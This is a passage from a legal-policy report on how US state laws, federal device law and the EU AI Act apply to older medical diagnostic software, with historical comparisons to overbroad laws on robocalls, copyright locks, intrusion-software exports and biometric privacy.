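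Neither wording helps with software that Congress removed from the device definition. Suppose a small company sells clinics a regression that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, a kind of score the FDA's 2026 guidance treats leniently. If the company never handles patient data, the HIPAA exemption probably doesn't protect it either. It may have to document the score's intended uses, training data and known limitations, notify clinics of significant updates, and keep records for three years. The maker of an FDA-cleared cancer detector would have none of these duties under the act, even though a missed cancer is usually more dangerous than a slightly wrong risk estimate. The company's best defense would be that it owes the documents to nobody, because an exempt clinic isn't a "deployer".

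A device exemption can also miss models that hospitals build for themselves, because the FDA may never have reviewed them. Colorado addresses this by exempting HIPAA-covered hospitals and excluding anyone who develops a tool only for internal use. A state that copied only the device exemption would still regulate these models.

The device exemption can also be too broad. If the FDA cleared a chatbot that recommends treatment, it would be exempt from Colorado's rules on explanations and human review. The FDA reviews whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, which doesn't settle whether patients should know they are talking to a machine or be able to ask a person to reconsider. Vermont's therapy law, which allows FDA-authorized software that a professional prescribes, raises the same concern.

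Colorado's HIPAA exemption applies to the provider, so no one has to classify the software. This helps a clinic that can't find out how a 1990s program was built. But the exemption covers a clinic's chatbot as fully as its sepsis alarm. It also substitutes a privacy law for rules on accuracy and fairness, which HIPAA mostly doesn't address.

On September 4, 2026, ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 503, California's bias bill. It objected, among other things, that the bill took too little account of FDA-cleared products. It wanted any documentation that developers prepare for federal regulators to also satisfy the state's transparency and bias rules, and warned that duplicate requirements could keep cleared products out of California. Newsom signed the bill.

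Colorado has enacted similar provisions, but they include a test of equivalence. The 2024 act accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The 2026 act accepts notices that lenders already send under federal credit law if they also contain what Colorado requires. ATA Action's letter proposed no such test. One is needed because an older device, such as a CAD program that reached the market in the early 2000s, may have a federal file with little information on how well it works for different groups of women, which a bias law is meant to reveal. With a test of equivalence, this fix keeps the state's protection and removes only the duplicate work, but it does nothing for software that has no FDA file.

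California's AB 3030 excludes older tools without mentioning the FDA because it covers only generative AI. A clinic can usually tell whether a product holds conversations or writes text, although products that put a chatbot in front of an old formula remain hard cases. The bigger drawback is that a law this narrow does not regulate older software. That would not have suited Colorado, where legislators wanted to prevent discrimination by any kind of scoring tool.

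The next table assumes a law with a definition of AI as broad as Colorado's new one and applies each repair separately. For each tool, it shows whether a HIPAA-covered clinic in the state would be free of the law's duties.

| Tool | Exempt FDA-regulated devices | Exempt HIPAA-covered providers | Accept FDA paperwork | Cover only generative or conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered |
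| PHQ-9 on a tablet, if not a "calculator" | Probably not free | Free | No, because there is no FDA file | Free |
| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Free if the FDA oversees it; unclear if the hospital built it | Free | Only if the maker has an FDA file | Free |
| Logistic regression sepsis score | Same as the alarm | Free | Same as the alarm | Free |
| 1990s mammography CAD | Free | Free | Partly, because the file may be thin | Free |
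| Retinal neural network | Free | Free | Mostly | Free |
| Chatbot on a large language model | Free only if the FDA regulates it as a device | Free | Only if it has an FDA file | Covered |

Narrowing the conditions that trigger the law is the only change that would exempt every older tool and still cover the chatbot. If legislators want to keep some control over older tools, the best option is probably a broad law that accepts equivalent FDA documents and exempts low-risk scores by name.

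### Does federal device law already override state rules?

Device makers may not need an exemption if federal law already displaces the state's rules. When Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, it barred states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones (21 U.S.C. 360k). The bar applies when the state requirement relates to the device's safety or effectiveness, or to another matter that the federal requirement covers.

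*Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, by Sreekumar and Horton, explains that the effect depends mainly on how a device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker that had 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because clearance had required the maker to show that the pacemaker resembled an existing product, not that it was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with premarket approval burst during a heart procedure. The Court held that the FDA's full review had set requirements for that catheter, so the patient could not use state law to demand a different design or label. Patients can still sue over conduct that also breaks the FDA's rules.

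The protection is therefore weak for most diagnostic software, because 510(k) clearance is by far the most common route to market. However, Sreekumar and Horton note that some courts have found the FDA's special controls specific enough to override state requirements. CAD programs have had such controls since 2020. The retinal device IDx-DR has a stronger case than most, because the FDA examined its safety directly and wrote special controls for its type.

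The oldest CAD programs may have started with the best protection, because early products such as the ImageChecker needed premarket approval. The FDA has since moved these programs to a lower risk class, and it is unclear how much of that protection remains.

Preemption has the same gap as a device exemption. Section 360k applies only to devices, so it doesn't help the maker of a heart risk score that Congress removed from the definition of a device.

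### Does it reach notices and rules on medical practice?

Section 360k probably doesn't preempt the Texas notice duties, because they apply to doctors and clinics and don't change the device or its label. Telling a patient that a radiologist uses detection software also has little to do with whether the software is safe or effective. The fact that the Texas laws cover all AI wouldn't be enough on its own to avoid preemption, because the Court held in *Riegel* that even general state rules can be requirements on a device.

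A requirement that developers document their products is more vulnerable to federal preemption. The special controls for CAD already require makers to describe the algorithm and its limitations. If a state required different information on the same subjects, a maker could plausibly argue that the state was adding to a federal requirement. Colorado avoids this dispute by exempting devices, but California's SB 503 may not.

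Rules on who may practice medicine are the hardest for federal law to preempt. Suppose California's medical board decided that AB 1979 requires a clinician to interpret every retinal photograph. The maker of IDx-DR would argue that the FDA has found the device safe and effective without that step. California would answer that it was regulating clinics and licenses, not the device. A long-standing FDA regulation supports California by excluding state requirements on the practice of medicine and related professions from preemption under section 360k. The state would probably win unless its rule made the device impossible to use as the FDA authorized. The Illinois ban on detecting mental states would probably survive too, because it depends on the license of the person using the software.

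### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any general law that overrides state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 could not override them by itself, but it directed federal agencies to challenge them. The most relevant result for Colorado is the Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case. The court's pause on enforcement in that case extends to any law that replaced the 2024 act and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction, so Colorado's attorney general may be unable to act on early violations of the 2026 act. The pause doesn't affect the state's separate therapy law.

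The most ambitious bill came from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported their draft on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page text would also require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

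Even if it passed, the draft might do little for clinics. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as applying to state laws on AI development. Depending on the final wording, the freeze might cover documentation duties like Colorado's. The Illinois therapy act and the Texas notice laws govern how professionals use software, so they would probably stay in force.

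Opponents dispute the executive branch's power to act alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could set a federal standard. A clinic in Denver should therefore have its general notice ready by January 1.

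## How does the European Union treat software covered by both device law and AI law?

The European Union applies both laws at once. Diagnostic software must already meet the EU's device rules, and from August 2, 2028, most diagnostic software that counts as AI must also meet the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems. Products on sale before that date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their makers significantly change the design.

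The overlap between device law and AI law is deliberate, unlike much of the spillover from the Illinois therapy act. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and imposes few requirements on most others. Older software therefore faces serious new obligations only if it counts as AI and is high-risk.

### From a list of techniques to inference

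The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal defined AI as software that was developed with a method listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and "statistical approaches".

Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that almost all software would qualify as AI under the proposal, since even a program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure. On that reading, a tablet that averaged a patient's last three PHQ-9 totals would have been AI. Glauner also argued that AI-specific rules were mostly unnecessary because existing laws already covered particular uses.

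Article 3(1) of the final act drops the list and uses the inference definition, in wording close to the OECD's. It adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" keeps locked software within the definition. The preamble excludes hand-written rules but states that software can infer from knowledge that experts have encoded.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act without changing the definition of AI in Article 3(1), but it gives further evidence that a system need not learn from data to count as AI under the act. It includes expert systems in a list of AI types for outside assessors, and it applies the act's data-quality rules only to the test data if the maker did not train the system.

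### What the Commission tried to exclude

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice will have the last word. The guidelines exclude four kinds of software:

- basic data processing, such as calculating an average from a survey, which involves no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage
- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a traditional chess program
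- simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule would perform equally well, such as forecasting a price from its historical average
- software that improves or speeds up established methods of mathematical optimization

Most of the example tools are easy to classify. The PHQ-9 on a tablet is basic data processing, and the fixed-rule sepsis alarm only executes rules that people wrote. The retinal network is plainly AI. A CAD program with weights fitted to graded mammograms is probably AI too, because the guidelines give diagnostic software trained on labeled medical images as an example of AI. A CAD program that uses only hand-set filters and cutoffs might count as a classical heuristic.

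The guidelines also treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from 1971, would therefore probably qualify, although a much newer sepsis alarm would not. An alarm with several hundred interacting rules would fall between the two, and the guidelines set no threshold.

Logistic regression is the hardest method to classify. The guidelines' passage on optimization treats it as an established method that does not go beyond basic data processing. But a regression learns its weights from data, and the guidelines describe basic data processing as involving no learning. Critics have also pointed to credit scoring, which the act lists as a high-risk use and which lenders have long done with logistic regression. If regressions were not AI, the act would not cover many of the credit scores its drafters had in mind.

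The maker of a sepsis score could still rely on the passage, but a regulator could answer that it covers software that speeds up optimization, not a regression that predicts illness in a patient. The regulator's reading is better because it avoids the contradiction. The exclusion for simple prediction probably wouldn't help the maker either, since it depends on performance, and a useful sepsis score has to do better than an average. Oddly, that test gives a model a better chance of escaping the act if it performs poorly.

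### How a device becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the act, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The list includes the 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its companion regulation for laboratory tests.

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products. Devices in higher classes need a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to check products before sale.

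Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Nearly all commercial diagnostic software therefore needs assessment by a notified body, which makes any of it that counts as AI high-risk under the AI Act.

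The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision-support software that a clinician can check. A regression that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, which the FDA now treats leniently, would usually be in class IIa in Europe. The MDR often lets hospitals use tools they build for their own patients without review by a notified body, so such tools are probably not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

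The table assumes a commercial maker and a new product. The entries are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these tools.

| Tool | AI under the EU definition? | Outside device assessment? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | No | No | No |
| PHQ-9 on a tablet | No | Probably, if it informs a diagnosis | No |
| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
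| Logistic regression sepsis score | Disputed, probably | Yes | Disputed, probably |
| 1990s mammography CAD | Probably, if data set its weights | Yes | Probably |
| Retinal neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot on a large language model | Yes | Only if its maker gives it a medical purpose | Only if it needs that assessment |

In Europe, software that falls outside the AI definition can still need a device assessment. The sepsis alarm, for example, probably isn't AI but still needs one.

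### What the AI Act adds to device law

Makers of high-risk devices must satisfy both laws, and some of the duties cover the same ground.

| Subject | Device law already requires | The AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reducing risks to patients and users | Attention to fundamental rights, including discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence that the device works as intended | Relevant, representative training and test data, and checks for bias |
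| Documentation | A technical file | Details of the model's design, training and data |
| Quality system | Procedures for design, production and complaints | Procedures for managing data and meeting the act |
| Human oversight | Safe design and instructions | Design that lets a person understand, override or stop the system |
| Records of use | No general duty to log events | Automatic logs |
| Clinics | Mostly national rules | Trained people to oversee the system, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months |

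The EU argues in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that the two sets of rules complement each other, because the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behavior. The argument is convincing for logs, representative data and the duties on clinics. It is weaker for risk management, documentation and quality systems, where a maker has to extend work it already does. The act reduces this extra work by allowing one technical file and one quality system, which the notified body checks in a single assessment.

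The data duty would be the hardest for an older product to meet. A company that trained a CAD program in the 1990s may not know the age or ethnicity of the women whose mammograms it used. Without those records, it would have to collect new data, rebuild the program or stop selling it.

### When an old program gets an update

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts most older products. The act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect, which for devices is August 2, 2028. The 2026 regulation clarifies that the exemption covers a "type and model", not just individual copies, so a maker that lawfully sold one copy in the EU before that date can keep selling the same model afterward.

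Suppose a company has sold the same mammography CAD program in Europe since 2012. In September 2028 it releases a routine update that closes a security hole, corrects a printing error and supports a new version of Windows. The program still marks the same places on the same images. Its design has not changed significantly, so the company has no new obligations under the AI Act, even for copies sold to first-time buyers in 2029.

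Now suppose the next update also refits the program's weights, because newer mammography machines produce sharper images. The act does not define a significant change in design. EU device regulators have interpreted a similar phrase in the MDR's transitional rules, and their guidance treats major algorithm changes and new diagnostic features as significant, but not bug fixes. If AI regulators follow that approach, the possible updates divide roughly like this:

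| Update to the CAD program | Does it end the protection? |
|---|---|
| Security patch or bug fix | No |
| Support for a new operating system | Probably not |
| Lower threshold, so that the program marks more places | Disputed |
| Weights refitted to newer images | Probably |
| Neural network in place of hand-picked features | Yes |
| New function, such as predicting a woman's future cancer risk | Yes |

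The protection gives makers a reason to leave old software unchanged. If a change in images or patients makes the program less accurate, refitting it could bring the full set of high-risk duties under the AI Act, while leaving it alone would add none. Device law still requires the maker to monitor the product and correct safety problems. This limits the damage, but may not catch a slow decline in accuracy. Makers also have a reason to release major improvements before August 2028.

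The FDA's change control plans, which let makers get future updates cleared in advance, reduce this problem in the United States. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning, but the maker has to describe the changes in its first assessment under the act, which a protected older product has never had.

Article 111(2) also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline could affect European hospitals, many of which are publicly owned. The maker of a CAD program could argue that a public hospital provides a service and is not an authority, or that it designed the program for hospitals of every kind. Both arguments are reasonable, but the text doesn't settle either one, so a maker with many public customers can't safely assume that an unchanged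 program will stay exempt.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Makers want these standards because the law presumes that a product that follows them meets the corresponding duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

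Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The regulation took effect on July 27 and delayed the high-risk rules for devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Systems on the act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, must comply from December 2, 2027. That list also includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which can be a medical device too. Such a product follows the device route for assessment, but the regulation seems to leave open which date applies.

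The AI Act's duties still apply directly to medical devices, although Parliament had wanted to change this. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, describes Parliament's March amendments, which would have moved product laws from Section A to Section B of the act's first annex. Only a few of the act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, and the product laws are supposed to incorporate the rest. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the duties under both laws to apply in parallel and largely succeeded, according to the device makers' association MedTech Europe. The final text moved only the machinery law to Section B.

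The compromise gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to identify and limit duplicate duties. It may limit them only where device law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. This condition is similar to the equivalence test in Colorado's laws, except that the Commission applies it in advance to whole types of product. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 1, 2027 on combining the two sets of rules. Device makers will have about a year to use them.

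Notified bodies that already check medical devices may assess AI devices under the new rules if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

### The other proposal

Another bill could still take devices out of the AI Act's direct reach. The Commission proposed it on December 16, 2025, to simplify the MDR and the law on laboratory tests. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients. The bill would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, according to its official title as listed by the Austrian Parliament. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that this would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

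Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the bill would also relax the classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. If a simple risk score moved down to class I, it would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk under Article 6(1). A change to a device classification rule could therefore ease the requirements on low-risk scores more than any change to the AI definition.

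The bill is not yet law. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), from the Spanish medical news outlet Redacción Médica. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Until they do, makers should plan for direct AI Act duties from August 2028.

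### Is the overlap worth its cost?

Device makers object mainly to having two sets of rules for one product. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supported Parliament's position in the spring and stressed that human oversight, transparency, data governance and logging would remain. The association wanted the specialists who already assess devices to check these safeguards under device law. After the Council's approach prevailed, MedTech Europe called the revision of device law "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

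BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, pressed in the other direction during the negotiations on the original act, arguing for broader coverage and more outside assessment. That argument has some force for older software because, under device law, a notified body can find that a CAD program works well overall without the public ever learning how well it works for women with dense breasts or for ethnic groups that were rare in its training data.

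Legal scholars have criticized the omnibus for changing too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The criticism is fair in the short term, since device makers gained a year but kept all their duties. It may prove too harsh if the Commission uses its new power to remove duplicate requirements. Glauner made a much stronger prediction, that the 2021 proposal would make safety-critical AI in health care almost impossible in Europe. This remains untested because the device duties have not started.

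There is little evidence on cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), a trade news article, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added costs per system for certain high-risk AI. The estimate isn't specific to medical devices, whose makers may pay less because they already have quality systems. The cost would be small for a product used in hundreds of hospitals. But it could equal most of a year's revenue for an old program with 20 customers paying €2,000 a year, and the maker might well withdraw the program instead.

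There appear to be no public figures on how many products makers have withdrawn, or plan to withdraw, because of the overlap. Withdrawals are most likely when an old program first needs a major update after August 2028.

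## What happened when earlier technology laws were defined too broadly?

Between 1991 and 2013, lawmakers and governments aimed four measures at telemarketers, software pirates, spyware sellers and companies that collect fingerprints. The wording of each also covered people who had no part in the problem, including hospitals in two cases. Corrections came four to 30 years after adoption. Until then, those people faced lawsuits and expensive repairs, or gave up lawful work.

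### Robocalls and smartphones

In 1991, American telemarketers were using machines that dialed numbers at random or in sequence. The machines could ring emergency lines by chance or tie up every phone in an office with consecutive numbers. Congress responded with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which forbids most calls to cellphones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the recipient has agreed.

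The Telephone Consumer Protection Act defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them (quoted in Levenson, 2021, *Supreme Court Sides With Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*). In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, decided that a device's capacity included functions it could gain from new software. Because an app can add a dialing function to a smartphone, every smartphone was potentially an autodialer.

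In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington set aside the FCC's reading of the robocall law. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Critical Takeaways DC Circuit's Long Awaited Robocall Ruling*, quotes the court's objection to an "eye-popping sweep" under which anyone who called or texted from a smartphone without advance consent would break federal law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018), Congress had hundreds of thousands of telemarketers in mind, but the FCC's reading covered hundreds of millions of people.

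The cost fell on businesses more than on phone owners. Recipients can claim $500 for each call or text, or three times that if the caller acted knowingly or willfully, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *D.C. Circuit Issues Awaited Decision Striking Down Key Provisions*. A retailer that sent one unwanted text to each of 20,000 people on a stored list risked a claim of $10 million, and its liability could depend on what its software was able to do. Class actions sought billions of dollars in total over two decades, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, but that figure doesn't show how much companies paid. Clinics had some protection because the 2018 ruling upheld an FCC exemption for time-sensitive health care calls, according to Justia's *ACA International v. FCC* (2018).

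The 2018 ruling offered no definition to replace the FCC's, and the federal appeals courts then disagreed about the statute. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a system was an autodialer if it merely stored numbers and dialed them automatically. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Facebook v. Duguid* in April 2021, six years after the FCC's order and 30 years after the act. Noah Duguid had received login alerts from Facebook by text in 2014, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The Court ruled unanimously that a device is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator.

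Consumer advocates complained that the ruling exempted real robocallers. Most companies now dial from lists of known customers or purchased numbers, and software that texts a million people from such a list falls outside the definition. Shanor describes the technology still covered as obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. Senator Ed Markey, who had sponsored the 1991 act as a member of the House, called the ruling disastrous and promised a new bill.

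The complaint is fair, but it leaves out a separate clause of the act that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling did not change that clause, so the act still covers the typical recorded sales call. The clause has also been easier to apply to new technology than the definition of an autodialer. In 2024 the FCC applied it to AI-generated voices without any change to the statute. The clause describes what the person who answers the phone hears, while the definition depends on how dialing machines chose numbers in 1991.

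### Piracy and broken scanners

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 because digital files had become easy to copy. Section 1201 forbids anyone to get around a technical lock, such as encryption or a password, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, even if the person copies nothing. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban applies to the password on an ultrasound machine's service menu as well as to the encryption on a film.

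Manufacturers of medical equipment put digital locks on diagnostic programs, error logs and manuals. Hospitals and independent repair companies that needed those files to fix a scanner risked breaking an anti-piracy law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) collects their evidence. A trade group for independent repairers testified that its members charged $150 to $200 an hour, while manufacturers charged $600 to $800 with a four-hour minimum, so even a short visit cost at least $2,400. Other witnesses described equipment standing idle during the COVID-19 pandemic, and older machines that manufacturers no longer serviced.

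Manufacturers answered that outside repairs were dangerous. The trade association AdvaMed counted at least 281 adverse events associated with outside servicing from 2012 to 2017, but that figure means little without the number of repairs or a comparable count for the manufacturers' own technicians. The FDA told the Copyright Office that the evidence was insufficient to show a widespread public health problem and did not justify new rules for independent repairers.

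The ban also led to large judgments. Philips sued the repair company Transtate, and in 2023 a jury found that Transtate had broken section 1201 and a federal computer fraud law. The final judgment in *Philips Medical Systems Nederland B.V. v. TEC Holdings, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, orders Transtate to pay about $4.2 million. It also orders Philips to pay about $2.5 million for unfairly withholding information that Transtate needed for repairs. In April 2026 the judge refused to undo the verdict against Transtate (Weld, 2026, *NC Judge Won't Undo $4M Philips Copyright Verdict*).

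AuntMinnie's *Philips charges service firm with hacking scanners* (2019) reports that Philips also sued Summit Imaging in 2019, alleging that the repair company unlocked ultrasound features that customers hadn't paid for. If true, that conduct is much closer to what Congress wanted to stop than ordinary repair is.

Congress had foreseen that the ban might block lawful uses, so it let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. Summit and Transtate asked for one, and the Librarian granted it in October 2021, 23 years after the act. The exemption lets people bypass locks on medical devices when necessary for "diagnosis, maintenance, or repair". They may restore a machine to its original specifications but not modify it. The Librarian cannot lift a separate ban on supplying unlocking tools, so a hospital may be allowed to bypass a lock but unable to buy a tool to do it.

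The exemption did not protect Transtate retroactively. All the findings against the company concerned work done before the exemption, according to 24x7's *Avante Health Solutions Announces Major Right to Repair Development*, which gives the repairer's own account.

Two device makers' associations, one of them AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court revived it in 2024. The judge then ruled for the Library in July 2025, and the appeals court agreed on September 1, 2026. The appeals court reasoned that repairers use a scanner's operating software to make a broken machine work and don't sell copies of it (opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). Manufacturers may lose repair business, but copyright does not protect them from that competition.

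The exemption is still not secure. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which had drawn "meaningful opposition" (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must make their case again and submit evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027 to respond, and the current exemption lasts until October 2027.

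The repair exemption probably wouldn't help a clinic find out whether its old mammography program counts as AI, because opening a locked program to see where its weights came from is not a repair.

### Spyware and security research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods. Companies had been selling governments programs that secretly took over the phones and computers of dissidents and journalists, and the new controls were meant to restrict that trade.

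The definition covers software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. This includes spyware, but also the short programs that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The agreement controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as controlled technology.

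In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to put the controls into American law. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) states that the controls would cover products for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its own network, and private research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. The department planned to refuse most applications for items that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker.

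The rule would also have applied to conversations. An American would usually have needed a license to share this know-how with a foreign person, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. A researcher in Boston might have had to wait for a license before warning a software company in Germany about a security flaw in its product.

The Commerce Department asked for comments and received 264. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule would directly affect his research and damage American cyber-defense companies. Bratus (2015) added that the department's attempt to clarify the text had left it too broad and ambiguous. *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

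The department dropped the 2015 text and never enforced it, so its direct effect in the United States was mostly to take up lawyers' time and create uncertainty. Other countries had already adopted the controls, and in September 2015 HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version. Such contests reward researchers for finding flaws and reporting them to manufacturers, so the withdrawal was a small loss to security.

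The United States then asked the other members for new wording. A first attempt in 2016 mostly failed, but in December 2017, four years after adopting the original text, the members agreed to exclude technology that people share for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also replaced the loose phrase on operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which better describes what a spyware operator does. The Commerce Department published its own version in October 2021, which included a license exception for many legitimate exports and took effect in March 2022.

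### Fingerprints and medicine cabinets

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers. Legislators passed it after a company that ran fingerprint payments in shops went bankrupt, leaving customers unsure who would get their data.

The act explicitly excludes X-rays, mammograms and other diagnostic images from its definition of biometric identifiers. Another exclusion, which is much less clear, covers "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" or data that a company gathers, uses or keeps for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

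Many hospitals keep drugs in cabinets that open when a nurse scans a finger, which helps prevent theft and shows who took what. In April 2018 Lucille Mosby, a pediatric nurse, filed a class action against Ingalls Memorial Hospital and the cabinet's maker, and nurses at another hospital brought a similar case. The scans came from nurses rather than patients, but they were used to give out medicine, which is treatment. The nurses argued that the whole exclusion covered only patients' information, because that is what HIPAA protects. The Appellate Court of Illinois (2022) sided with them.

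Plaintiffs can win under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) without showing harm, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Illinois Supreme Court Issues Rare Win for BIPA Defendants*. The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan creates a new claim. A nurse who opened a cabinet by biometric scan ten times a shift for 200 shifts could in theory claim $2 million for negligent violations, although judges may award less. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) reported that multimillion-dollar settlements encouraged more suits.

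On November 30, 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appellate court. It gave weight to the "or" between information from patients and information for treatment, payment or operations. Sidley's *In a Win for Defendants, Illinois Supreme Court Holds That Health Care* (2023) says that the source of information in the second category does not matter. The nurse's finger scan therefore fell outside the act. The decision came 15 years after the act passed and five and a half years after Mosby sued.

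In *Shook Obtains Impactful BIPA Ruling from Illinois Supreme Court*, the hospital's lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon expected the court's decision to affect dozens of pending class actions against health care companies. The decision did not exempt hospitals entirely, since a scan used for a purpose unrelated to health care could still be covered. In August 2024, legislators responded to the multiplying claims by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

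### Which correction worked best?

The table compares the four cases.

| | Robocall act (1991) | Copyright lock rule (1998) | Wassenaar controls (2013) | Illinois biometric act (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Machines that dial at random or in sequence | Pirates | Sellers of spyware | Companies that collect biometric data without consent |
| Words at issue | "Capacity" | "Effectively controls access" | "Intrusion software" | An ambiguous health care exclusion |
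| Also covered | Potentially every smartphone | Repair of medical equipment | Security testing and research | Nurses' finger scans |
| Main cost | Class actions | Expensive repairs, delays, lawsuits | Uncertainty, canceled work | Class actions and settlements |
| Correction | Supreme Court ruling, 2021 | Exemption, 2021, renewable every three years | Amended text, 2017 | State supreme court ruling, 2023 |
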